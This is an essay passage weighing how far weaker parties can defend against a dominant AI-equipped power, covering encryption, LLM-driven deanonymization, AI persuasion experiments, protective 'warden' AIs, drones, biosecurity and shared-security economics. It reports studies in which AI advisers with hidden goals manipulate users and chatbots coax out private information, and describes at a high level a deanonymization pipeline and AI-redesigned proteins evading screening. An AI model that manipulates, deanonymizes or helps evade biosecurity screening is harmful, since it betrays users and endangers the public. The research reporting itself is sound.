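A holder with well-defended computers can still lose to a hegemon that reads its messages, tracks its members or persuades them to give up. Secrecy, surveillance and persuasion are separate contests, and a weak holder has a much better chance in some than in others.

### Keeping secrets

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number, the key, so that only someone who has the key can read it. If the method has no flaw, an attacker without the key has to try keys one by one, which is called brute force. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work but adds almost nothing to the user's.

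Like a longer password, a longer encryption key is harder to guess. Five more bits cancel out a hegemon's thirtyfold lead in computing power, and ten cancel out a thousandfold lead. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A million computers that each tried a trillion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. With AES, the most widely used standard, a 256-bit key takes the user roughly 40 percent more computing than a 128-bit key, but it multiplies the attacker's work by 2¹²⁸. Against brute force, r is far above any self-protection threshold.

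A better AI model doesn't make brute force much easier, but it might find a flaw in the encryption method or in the program that runs it. The methods that let strangers agree on a key over the internet depend on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard, and a large quantum computer could solve the ones behind the older methods. Holders can switch to newer methods, but this won't protect messages the hegemon has already copied.

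The hegemon will usually find it easier to bypass the encryption than to break it. If it hacks into a phone or laptop, it can read messages before the device encrypts them. It can also collect metadata that encrypting a message doesn't hide, such as who wrote to whom, when, how often and from where. If a service provider keeps the keys, a government can order it to hand over its customers' messages. End-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient have the keys, prevents this unless the provider sends its users an altered app.

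Rented AI creates another gap, because the provider's computers normally have to process the user's text in readable form. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 82 percent of users called their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, a larger share than said the same of email. A chatbot can also get people to volunteer secrets, for example by telling them that most users share their full budget to get the best advice. *Power of Words* (2025) reports that people disclosed significantly more to a chatbot built to draw out private information, yet rated it empathetic and trustworthy.

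A lone holder can keep its own files secret, even from a hegemon with a better model, if it holds the encryption keys, runs its AI on its own machines and keeps intruders out of them. It has less control over secrets it shares, since the hegemon can attack whichever recipient has the weakest security.

### Hiding from an AI that reads everything

Even a state that could collect everyone's data used to need people to read it and connect the pieces. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do much of this work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a description of each person and let it search the web. The agent correctly identified 226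 users, or 67 percent, and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right.

Each search cost between $1 and $4. At that price, a hegemon could try to identify a million people for $1 million to $4 million. If a human investigator needed four hours per person at $50 an hour, the same job would cost $200 million.

Lermen and colleagues also built a method for matching accounts across large collections of profiles. A model first extracts clues from a person's posts, such as their job, interests and writing habits. A search program then finds the profiles with the most similar clues, and a model picks the best match among them. The system estimates its confidence in that match and names nobody if the confidence is too low. With the threshold set so that 99 percent of the matches it named were correct, the system linked 45.1 percent of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile, compared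 with 0.1 percent for an older technique.

People determined to stay anonymous would be harder to find than these users, who had published their identities. But a hegemon could search for people who are both rare and hard to find. One test matched separate periods of the same people's activity on Reddit. When only one profile in 10,000 had a match, the method still found about 9 percent of true matches at 90 percent accuracy.

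A careful person can use separate accounts, avoid mentioning work or home, and have an AI rewrite posts to remove clues. This helps, but Lermen and colleagues cite research showing that the rewritten text can still give people away. Nobody can reliably take back old posts or change what friends, employers and phone companies have recorded. Other work they cite found that knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95 percent of the people in a set of mobile phone records. Zip code, birth date and gender could do the same for 87 percent of the US population.

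Websites could limit how quickly outsiders copy their data, but this doesn't help if the hegemon owns the website or can give orders to its owner. AI companies could try to block such searches, but Lermen and colleagues doubt that this would work because each step looks like harmless summarizing, searching or ranking.

A lone person can't stay hidden from a determined hegemon. Having an equally good model would not help much, because other people hold most of the evidence. A large company or a state can protect its internal records better, although it can't hide its existence.

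Surveillance makes other attacks easier, though it doesn't defeat a holder by itself. In one study that Lermen and colleagues cite, AI agents compiled comprehensive profiles of 88 percent of their targets, then wrote deceptive emails that people clicked on about as often as emails by human experts. A hegemon could also use metadata to see which holders were starting to form a coalition, and attack them before they finished.

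### How well AI persuades

The best evidence on persuasion comes from a 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group talked to an AI about something nonpolitical.

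The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and had a strong incentive to do well because they were competing for a top prize of £1,000. Some came back for a second experiment after about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

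| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's additional shift (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the persuader group.

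In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making false claims.

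These results come from text conversations between paid participants and persuaders they didn't know, so they don't show that AI can persuade anyone of anything. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. A hegemon would therefore have to persuade people shortly before they made a decision, or keep talking to them.

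Hackenburg and colleagues compare AI with people, not a strong AI with a weaker one. If volume matters most, a holder's weaker model might supply counterarguments just as quickly. They also warn that the companies that build models can decide which positions those models will argue for. If a holder rents its AI from the hegemon, that AI might not argue against the hegemon.

### Warnings, labels and fact-checks

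One of the easiest defenses is to warn people in advance. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) describes two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to an AI instructed to change their political views. Some first read a short notice explaining that people can instruct AI models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in attitudes by 48 percent and had no significant effect on general trust in AI. Telling participants which side the AI would argue had no detectable additional effect.

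The study has not been peer reviewed, and it didn't test whether a warning keeps working after many conversations. If a warning also halved the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, the AI would be about as persuasive as their professional canvassers. A holder can give itself this warning without help, but it has to know or suspect that it is talking to an AI.

Labels are less promising. A provenance mark is a digitally signed record of which camera, program or organization produced a file. Forging the signature is about as hard as breaking encryption, but anyone can remove the mark from a copy, and a file with a valid mark can still contain false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce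 an AI's influence on what people chose. Perhaps the warning worked better because it explained how the AI might mislead people instead of only identifying the source.

Fact-checking can limit how far false claims spread. On the social network X, volunteers propose short notes to correct or explain posts, and an algorithm displays a note when people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to submit notes written by AI. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report that one AI writer now produces 52 percent of the notes that X displays. They work for SpaceXAI, which built that writer. They also cite earlier studies of notes in general, one of which found that reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared, and another that notes reduced the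 spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, an outside test, Li and Bakker (2026) published 1,614 notes by their own AI writer and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Centrist raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher, while right-leaning raters showed a much smaller preference. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which is one kind of material a hegemon might use. In February 2026, X also began letting volunteers revise notes drafted by its Grok model (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

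A lone holder cannot run such a system, which needs thousands of raters with different views. The platform's owner can also change the rules, although outsiders might notice because the algorithm and its data are public. The notes appear on public posts, so they don't protect someone in a private conversation with a persuasive AI.

### A personal AI on the holder's side

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a defense for those conversations. He was responding to a scenario in which superhuman AI kills almost everyone. He wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and is explicitly loyal to them. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have a slightly weaker AI to check what the persuader says. He cites a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone as an early example. He also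 wants people to get information from a wider range of sources, so that no single actor controls it all.

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested whether a second AI could protect people from an AI adviser working against them. The 120 participants made decisions, such as whom to hire or where to invest, with the adviser's help. In half of the conversations, the adviser had a hidden goal that went against the user's interests. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and sent them private warnings. The adviser with the hidden goal succeeded 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent with one, even though the warden was an older, weaker model.

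In simulations where AI models stood in for users, the warden's capability made little difference. The manipulative AI succeeded in 34.7 percent of conversations without a warden, 13.5 percent with a weak one and 10.8 percent with one as capable as itself. This is encouraging for a holder with an inferior model, but it is little evidence of how a warden would do against a persuader far more capable than any that exists today.

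Wardens also make mistakes. In the study with people, honest advisers succeeded 8.6 percentage points less often when a warden was present, partly because the warden mistook ordinary discussion of trade-offs for manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that the design of the warnings matters too. In their experiment with 150 people, warnings that could be dismissed reduced the share of manipulative recommendations that users followed from 71.7 to 53.7 percent. The reduction was smaller and not statistically significant when users had to write a response to each warning.

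The dismissible warnings worked even though users did not become noticeably more aware of the manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that such a monitor also persuades users, so a dishonest owner could use it to steer them. They want independent audits and a monitor that runs on the user's own device. Without these safeguards, a hegemon that supplied the monitor could read the holder's conversations and influence its decisions.

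Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, doubts that protective AI will arrive in time. In a comment on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), he asks where to find an AI that can talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody built it beforehand. He adds that even after Covid-19, governments did not shut down risky virus research, let alone invest heavily in defenses before the next disaster. Yudkowsky had not read Buterin's essay and was responding generally to people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead.

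The record so far mostly supports him. X's community notes began as a pilot in 2021, long after misleading posts had become common, and the wardens are still research prototypes. But the warden in the study was an off-the-shelf model with written instructions, so a holder could set up something similar quickly. The main obstacle may be getting people to use it. Buterin accepts that universal adoption would be very difficult in a short time, but suggests that protecting politicians, civil servants and other key decision makers might be enough.

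Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, raises two other problems. The first is that nobody in the scenario learns in time how to make AI loyal to anyone, which would rule out a loyal guardian. This problem does not arise if holders' AI systems obey them. The second is that, even then, the leading company and its AI may already be undermining anyone who tries to build a good enough guardian by the time it can be built.

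A lone person with a guardian can resist some persuasion but probably not a long campaign. If the adviser's 30.4 percent success rate applied independently to each conversation, the adviser would have about a 66 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, roughly the same as its chance in a single conversation without a guardian. Fewer contacts with the hegemon's AI and time to reconsider before a decision becomes final would both help.

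Organizations can also require several people to approve an important decision, such as handing over control of their computers. If three people had to agree and each had a guardian, the chance of persuading them all would be about 3 percent, compared with 28 percent without guardians. The real risk would be higher, because an argument that persuades one colleague is more likely to persuade the others.

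## Can each holder withstand physical attack?

A hegemon that cannot hack a holder's computers or persuade the holder's people to give up can still attack with soldiers, drones, missiles or disease. Both attack and defense require equipment, so even an excellent AI model cannot stop a missile unless its holder has something to fire at it.

### The three-to-one rule

Under an old rule of thumb, attackers need a 3-to-1 advantage to break through a prepared defense, because defenders can dig in, choose their ground and shoot from cover while attackers have to move in the open.

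But the attacker needs that advantage only where it chooses to strike. Suppose a defender spreads 100 brigades evenly over ten sectors of a front. The attacker needs 30 brigades to break through in one sector. In the other nine, it only has to hold against ten brigades per sector, and by the same rule it can do that with a third as many, or 30 in total. An attacker with 60 brigades can therefore break through a defense of 100, so r for the whole front is 0.6.

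The defender can do better by keeping a reserve. If it leaves five brigades in each sector and holds 50 back, it can put 55 in the attacker's path, provided the reserve arrives in time. The attacker then needs 165 brigades there and 15 elsewhere, so r rises to 1.8. If the defender doesn't see the attack coming and the reserve arrives too late, the attacker needs only 15 brigades at the point of attack and 15 elsewhere, so r falls to 0.3, one-sixth as much.

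The rule is also crude because it treats all brigades as equally good. Germany broke through in France in 1940 without a three-to-one advantage overall, and other attackers have failed with more than that.

### What sensors and drones change

Sensors could help defenders a great deal if they reveal where an attacker is gathering, because the defender in the example would then have time to move its reserve. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Offset-X Evolved* (2025), a set of proposals for US military strategy, claims that there is "no place to hide" in today's warfare, because sensors are everywhere and armies constantly listen for each other's signals.

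Drones can also attack troops on their way to the front. In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, Salinas and LeVay (2026) accept that drones kill with precision and affect where soldiers can move, but they question whether this is an age of poor maneuver. If armies learn to move despite drones, defenders may lose some of their present advantage. Drones are only part of the reason that attacks bring such heavy losses. RAND, an American research institute, found that armies in Ukraine have massed firepower mainly with artillery.

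Before the full-scale war in Ukraine, some scholars doubted that drones had changed warfare much. Calcara, Gilli and Gilli (2021) studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and found that drones had not tilted the balance toward attackers, replaced close combat or narrowed the gap between strong and weak forces. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara et al., 2022) explains that enemies can shoot drones down or hide from them, and that drones need costly equipment and trained operators. This suggests that a weak holder may not be able to catch up by buying drones.

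However, *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (2022) focuses on medium-altitude, long-endurance drones, which are large aircraft that can fly for many hours. An army can accept losing most of its cheap, disposable drones, so it matters less that each one is easy to shoot down.

AI could also reduce the need for drone operators. In a September 2024 talk, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre reported that people remotely piloted most of the drones in Ukraine, which made the drones completely dependent on a communications link. A small holder can stop such drones by jamming the link. Jamming doesn't stop a drone that can find its target by itself, and the hegemon can launch as many of these drones as it can build without training more pilots.

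### Many cheap drones against a few good ones

Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND think AI will make numbers more important. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), they advise the US military to use AI to take advantage of mass and deception. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes one of their examples, in which 300 robotic fighter jets, each able to destroy nine enemies for every one lost, meet 950 cheaper drones. By Lanchester's square law, the jets have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 304 left, but they would have lost if they had started with fewer than 900.

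The result depends heavily on the square law. Under the linear law, the jets would be worth 2,700 drones and would win with about 194 left. Horwood and colleagues found that the square law fits real air combat poorly, so ScienceBlog's claim that the swarm wins every time is too strong.

The argument about cost is more convincing. The RAND researchers estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 jet costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to an experimental American drone would. At that ratio, a swarm of 950 drones would cost about as much as 202 jets, which is about a third less than the other side's 300 jets. Robotic aircraft also need no pilot training, and an air force can store them for years with occasional tests.

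*Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) suggests that large numbers of cheap, expendable drones could let the United States deter or defeat a major power that has larger forces. A holder somewhat poorer than its enemy might benefit in the same way, especially if the enemy kept buying expensive jets. But a hegemon can buy cheap drones too, and a holder with one-thirtieth of the hegemon's resources could then afford only one-thirtieth as many.

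Better drones probably could not make up for a thirtyfold disadvantage in numbers. Germany's Me 262 jet of 1945 was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang, and the RAND researchers consider this about as large an advantage as anyone can expect against a sophisticated rival. Under the square law, a ninefold advantage in lethality would offset only a threefold disadvantage in numbers.

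### Can a small force hide?

A holder is more likely to withstand an attack if it can hide its forces from the hegemon. ScienceBlog reports that the RAND researchers imagine AI systems that manage deception by moving decoys, faking radio traffic and timing troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage.

Suppose a holder has ten missile launchers and adds 90 decoys, each costing a twentieth as much as a launcher. If the hegemon can't tell them apart, it has to destroy 100 targets instead of ten. The holder's costs rise by 45 percent and the hegemon's rise tenfold, so r becomes almost seven times as high. But if the hegemon's AI recognizes 90 percent of the decoys, the hegemon has to destroy only 19 targets, and r rises by about 30 percent.

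The RAND researchers expect hiding to work even against a much better AI, for two reasons. The first is that combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. This may protect a holder less than it seems, because the hegemon only needs a picture accurate enough to aim with. The second, stronger reason is that no AI can analyze information it doesn't have. For the same reason, they expect local units to keep making many of their own decisions, since those units know things that headquarters doesn't. A holder defending its own territory may likewise know more about it than the hegemon does.

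The hegemon can also mislead the defender about where it will attack, as the Allies did before the Normandy landings. If AI makes such deception easier, the defender's reserve may go to the wrong place or arrive too late. The Special Competitive Studies Project and the RAND researchers disagree about how well armies will be able to hide, and a holder would be reckless to assume that it can stay hidden while the hegemon cannot.

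A state can spread its forces over a large territory and build its own drones, so it may be able to inflict more losses than a moderately stronger invader will accept. Ukraine kept Russia from conquering it for years after the 2022 invasion, although Russia began with more than three times Ukraine's population and about nine times its economic output. But Ukraine received weapons, money and intelligence from other countries, so its survival doesn't show that a state can hold out alone.

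A city is harder to defend because it cannot move. Its defenders could make street fighting slow and bloody, but the hegemon could surround the city and cut off its food, water and electricity. A household might hide or flee, but it could not stop soldiers from taking its home and computers.

### The cost of stopping a drone

A defender can shoot down every drone and still lose if it runs out of interceptors before the attacker runs out of drones. The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop one incoming weapon divided by what the attacker spent on it. When the ratio is above 1, the attacker can exhaust the defender while spending less. The value of r for this kind of attack is the inverse of the ratio.

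The prices in this example are round numbers for illustration. An attacking drone costs $30,000, an interceptor missile costs $1 million, and the defender fires two missiles at each drone to be fairly sure of hitting it. Stopping a drone costs $2 million, so the cost-exchange ratio is about 67. A holder with $100 million to spend on missiles can stop 50 drones, which cost the attacker $1.5 million, but then has no missiles left to stop another.

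| Way of stopping a $30,000 drone | Cost per drone stopped | Cost-exchange ratio | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two $1 million missiles | $2,000,000 | 67 | 0.015 |
| Two $10,000 interceptor drones | $20,000 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| A $10 million laser that faces one raid of ten drones | $1,000,000 | 33 | 0.03 |
| The same laser over 1,000 raids of ten drones | $1,000 | 0.033 | 30 |

Cheap interceptors would shift a contest between equals in the defender's favor, because the defender would spend less than the attacker even when using two $10,000 interceptor drones per target. But a hegemon with thirty times the holder's budget could spend $3 billion on 100,000 drones. To stop them all with $100 million, the holder could spend no more than $1,000 on each.

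Each laser shot costs little more than the electricity it uses, so a laser is a good investment against small raids that continue for years. However, it has to keep its beam on one drone for some time before it can aim at another, and fog, rain and smoke weaken the beam. If the laser in the table can stop ten drones in one raid, a hegemon that knows this limit can send eleven at once. The holder then has to buy another laser, however cheap the shots are.

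A defender doesn't have to shoot at every drone. It can ignore those that are going to miss, put important machines underground and keep spare parts for the rest. But if the attacker sends a $3,000 decoy that draws two $1 million missiles, the cost-exchange ratio rises to about 667.

Small interceptor drones cannot catch fast missiles, so defenders have fewer cheap options against them. States rely mainly on the threat of retaliation to deter nuclear missile attacks.

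A rich state could protect its most important sites from limited raids, but probably not its whole territory from a hegemon thirty times as strong. A city might be able to defend a hospital and a power station with cheap interceptors. It would also have to repair whatever the attacker hit, and damage to one system can disrupt others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, give the example of New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when the airports reopened fairly quickly but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work.

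An ordinary household cannot shoot down drones and would have to shelter in a basement. The hegemon may not think it worth $30,000 to attack such a home, but it may be willing to spend that much to attack the home of a political leader or the engineer who runs a city's defenses.

### Does biology favor the attacker?

In the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on AI risks with contributions from more than 100 experts, Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 RAND paper on the offense-defense balance of biology. The paper suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One study is limited evidence, but there are good reasons to expect this result. An attacker can prepare a single disease, while defenders have to be ready for many. A contagious disease also spreads by itself, so the attacker doesn't have to pay more for each additional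 victim, as an attacker using drones does.

AI can help both attackers and defenders. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), researchers showed in late 2025 that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening programs missed their genetic sequences. The commission expects AI to help defenders by finding unusual patterns of disease in scattered human, animal and plant health records.

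AI models can provide a lot of information about laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which one model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. But a person who wants to make a weapon also has to get equipment and materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with this practical work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on tasks that modeled the process of making a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no human guidance. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5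 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

This result doesn't prove that AI is useless to beginners, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed 21 of them. Their combined estimate is that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

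The AI models in the trial date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. Participants also didn't have to obtain the materials or set up the laboratory. The result isn't reassuring, mainly because a hegemon could hire trained biologists and so wouldn't be stopped by the lack of practical skill that stopped nearly everyone in the trial. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may also get more from AI than beginners do, because they can recognize wrong answers and ask better questions.

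### Would a hegemon risk its own people?

A contagious disease could spread back to the hegemon's own population. The hegemon would have to weigh this danger even if the holder had no way to retaliate. A large state with busy ports and airports might have more people at risk than its target.

The hegemon could try to vaccinate its own population first, but it would be hard to vaccinate millions of people in secret, and the disease might later change enough to make the vaccine useless. It could instead use something that does not pass easily between people. The harm would then stay closer to the target, but the hegemon would lose the advantage of a weapon that spreads by itself.

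Advanced AI may weaken this restraint. Today's states need millions of healthy workers and soldiers. A hegemon whose factories and armed forces ran mostly on machines could isolate the few people it needed and wait for an epidemic to end. It would gain little from killing people it wanted to rule, but the threat alone might make them obey.

### Filters, masks and vaccines

A vaccine usually protects against one disease or a few related ones. Scientists have to identify the disease, design the vaccine and test it before factories can mass-produce it. For Covid-19, about eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first authorization of a vaccine after a large trial, and most of the world waited longer for doses. Bengio and colleagues think AI could speed up research on vaccines and drugs, but testing and manufacturing would still take time.

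Filters and masks can work against an airborne disease from the first day, even if nobody has identified it. In a simple model of infection, a person who would breathe in m infectious doses on average has a 1 − e^(−m) chance of infection. If m is 3, the chance is 95 percent. Suppose an air filter removes 80 percent of the particles in a room and a well-fitted respirator stops 95 percent of the rest. The person then breathes in 1 percent as much, and the chance of infection falls to about 3 percent. The attacker would need to release 100 times as much into the air to restore the original risk.

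This kind of defense can therefore raise r greatly, but people have to keep using it. If the same person removed the respirator for a tenth of the time, perhaps to eat, the chance of infection would rise to about 8 percent. A holder also has to get the equipment before the attack, because during an epidemic it will be competing with everyone else to buy respirators.

A large state with its own drug industry could probably survive a biological attack without allies, although many people might die before it had a vaccine. It could store respirators and medicines, restrict travel and keep essential workers apart. A small state could do most of this too, but it might have to wait for another country's vaccine.

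A city could install filters in schools, hospitals and offices and give respirators to the people who run its water and power systems. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, the city would have to prevent more than two-thirds of those infections to make the outbreak shrink. Even then, new cases would keep arriving unless the city kept out commuters and visitors.

A household has a much better chance against a disease than against soldiers or missiles. With respirators, an air filter and several weeks of food, it could stay inside through the worst of an outbreak. It would still need water and electricity, so its safety would depend on people outside who kept going to work.

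## Can a holder produce its defense alone?

Strong defense lets a holder do without allies only if the holder can turn its own resources into protection. Most holders depend on strangers for their computer security. They run software that other people wrote and usually wait for other people to fix it.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's zero-day model, the "defender" is everyone with an interest in patching the software, which could mean thousands of firms, a few volunteers and the security team of a large company. The model therefore doesn't assume that a holder can produce its defense alone. A single holder controls only its own share of D, so it may not be able to achieve the safety that comes from finding every flaw.

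### Ten users and ten flaws

Suppose ten holders use the same program, which has ten flaws, and each holder has one unit of effort to spend, enough to find one flaw. The hegemon spends ten units and finds all ten flaws. A holder that searches at random and tells nobody what it found fixes one flaw in its own copy and still faces nine zero-days.

If the holders share their findings, each gets everyone's fixes while running only one search. But some of them will find the same flaw. One random search misses any given flaw nine times in ten, so the chance that all ten searches miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. On average, about 3.5 zero-days remain. Bringing that number below one would take 22 random searchers.

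The holders could instead divide the program into ten parts. If each part contains one flaw and the holder searching it is sure to find it, no zero-days remain, for the same total effort of ten units.

Dividing the work requires more trust than random sharing. If one holder does nothing, the expected number of zero-days rises from about 3.5 to 3.9 under random sharing and from zero to one under division, and the hegemon may need only one. A member who secretly works for the hegemon could do the same damage by reporting that its part is clean.

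AI strengthens the case for dividing the work, because people who search with similar tools tend to find the same things. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who handles reports on the Linux kernel's security mailing list. Tarreau said the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, and five to ten a day by April 2026. Most of the recent reports were correct, he said, and every day different people reported the same bug. The kernel's guidance, *Security bugs*, tells anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" that left people spending all their time forwarding reports.

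If all ten holders in the example used the same model and it found the flaws in the same order for each of them, sharing would still leave nine zero-days, as many as working alone. A defender benefits from finding the same flaws as the attacker, but defenders who find the same flaws as each other waste effort.

Cheap AI could also make sharing unnecessary. If each holder could use ten units and searched systematically, it could find all ten flaws by itself. The group would use 100 units on a job that takes ten, but no holder would have to trust another. This works only for software the holder can change. A firm can repair its own copy of an open-source program, whose code anyone may read and modify, but it normally has to wait for the maker to fix a closed one.

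### When a neighbor has no protection

A holder that has fixed all its own flaws can still be harmed through someone else's computers, such as those of a supplier that has a password to its network. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) ask whether firms have enough reason to protect themselves when their risk depends on what others do. Their first example is an airline that checks its own passengers' bags but can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from a careless airline.

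Suppose two holders must each decide whether to buy protection. Let p be the chance that an unprotected holder suffers a direct breach, q the chance that harm reaches a holder through an unprotected neighbor, and L the loss, which a holder can suffer only once. Protection stops direct breaches but not harm that comes through the neighbor.

If the neighbor has protection, a holder without it expects to lose pL, so it should buy protection at any price below pL. If the neighbor has none, the holder expects to lose pL + (1 − p)qL without protection and qL with it, so protection is worth the difference, p(1 − q)L. This is less than pL because the harm may come through the neighbor anyway.

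With p = 0.2, q = 0.5 and L = 100, the two limits are 20 and 10. (Here q can be larger than p because an intruder may pass through the neighbor's computers without harming the neighbor.) If protection costs 15, a holder's expected total cost is:

| | Neighbor has protection | Neighbor has none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holder buys protection | 15 | 65 |
| Holder buys none | 20 | 60 |

Neither party gains by dropping protection if both have it, or by buying it alone if neither does. Both may therefore stay unprotected at a cost of 60 when they could each pay 15. Kunreuther and Heal find that, over a wide range of costs and risks, identical parties can end up with either everyone investing or nobody investing.

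The price of protection determines how much the holders have to coordinate. Below 10, each buys protection whatever the other does, so they don't need to talk. Between 10 and 20, each needs only to be confident that the other will buy it. Between 20 and 60, both would be better off if both bought protection, but each would save money by dropping its own, so they need an enforceable agreement. Above 60, protection costs more than it saves.

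So defense that takes few resources can remove the need to coordinate, as the first half of the two-part argument claims, but only if it takes few enough that a holder finds it worthwhile when its neighbors do nothing. A higher r helps because doubling r halves the resources a holder needs.

Having more neighbors makes the test harder to pass. With n unprotected neighbors that can each pass on harm independently, the lower limit becomes p(1 − q)ⁿL. In the example, three such neighbors reduce it from 10 to 2.5. With 69 neighbors and a q of only 1 percent for each, the limit is again about 10. A holder can raise the limit by cutting some connections, but it then loses their benefits.

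The holders don't all have to reach an agreement. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, study the smallest coalition whose investment can lead everyone else to invest, and show that no cheaper coalition would work. Suppose there are ten holders, protection costs 15, and q is 5 percent for each unprotected neighbor. When nobody has protection, it is worth about 12.6 to each holder, so nobody buys it. If four holders buy it together, it becomes worth about 15.5 to each of the other six, who then buy it too. The four can then disband, because each would now lose 20 by dropping protection to save 15. A subsidy that cut the price to 12 would have the same effect without a coalition.

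These calculations treat p and q as fixed, but a hegemon chooses its targets. When one holder buys protection, the hegemon may attack an unprotected neighbor instead, which gives that neighbor a stronger reason to buy protection. If the neighbor can't afford it, the first holder may only have redirected the attack to a neighbor who can pass on the harm.

### How separate efforts add up

Economists call security a public good if everyone can use it once it exists. They usually assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. A weakest-link good is only as large as the smallest contribution. On his imaginary island of Anarchia, each citizen builds a stretch of dike, and the sea comes in where the dike is weakest. For a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. If ten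 laboratories look for a vaccine, one working vaccine can be enough for everyone.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to computer security. When security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, only the party with the most to gain relative to its costs contributes. The same happens with best-shot goods. The other parties' inaction is an extreme form of the buck-passing of the 1930s.

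To see how much safety is lost when holders act alone, suppose that total effort X gives a shared system a 1 − e^(−X) chance of withstanding attack. Each of 70 holders gains 10 if the system works and loses 1 for each unit of effort it supplies. One holder will supply about 2.3 units, which gives a 90 percent chance of success, and stop there because it would lose more than it gained from further effort. The 70 holders' combined gain is highest at about 6.6 units, which would cut the chance of failure from 10 percent to about 0.14 percent.

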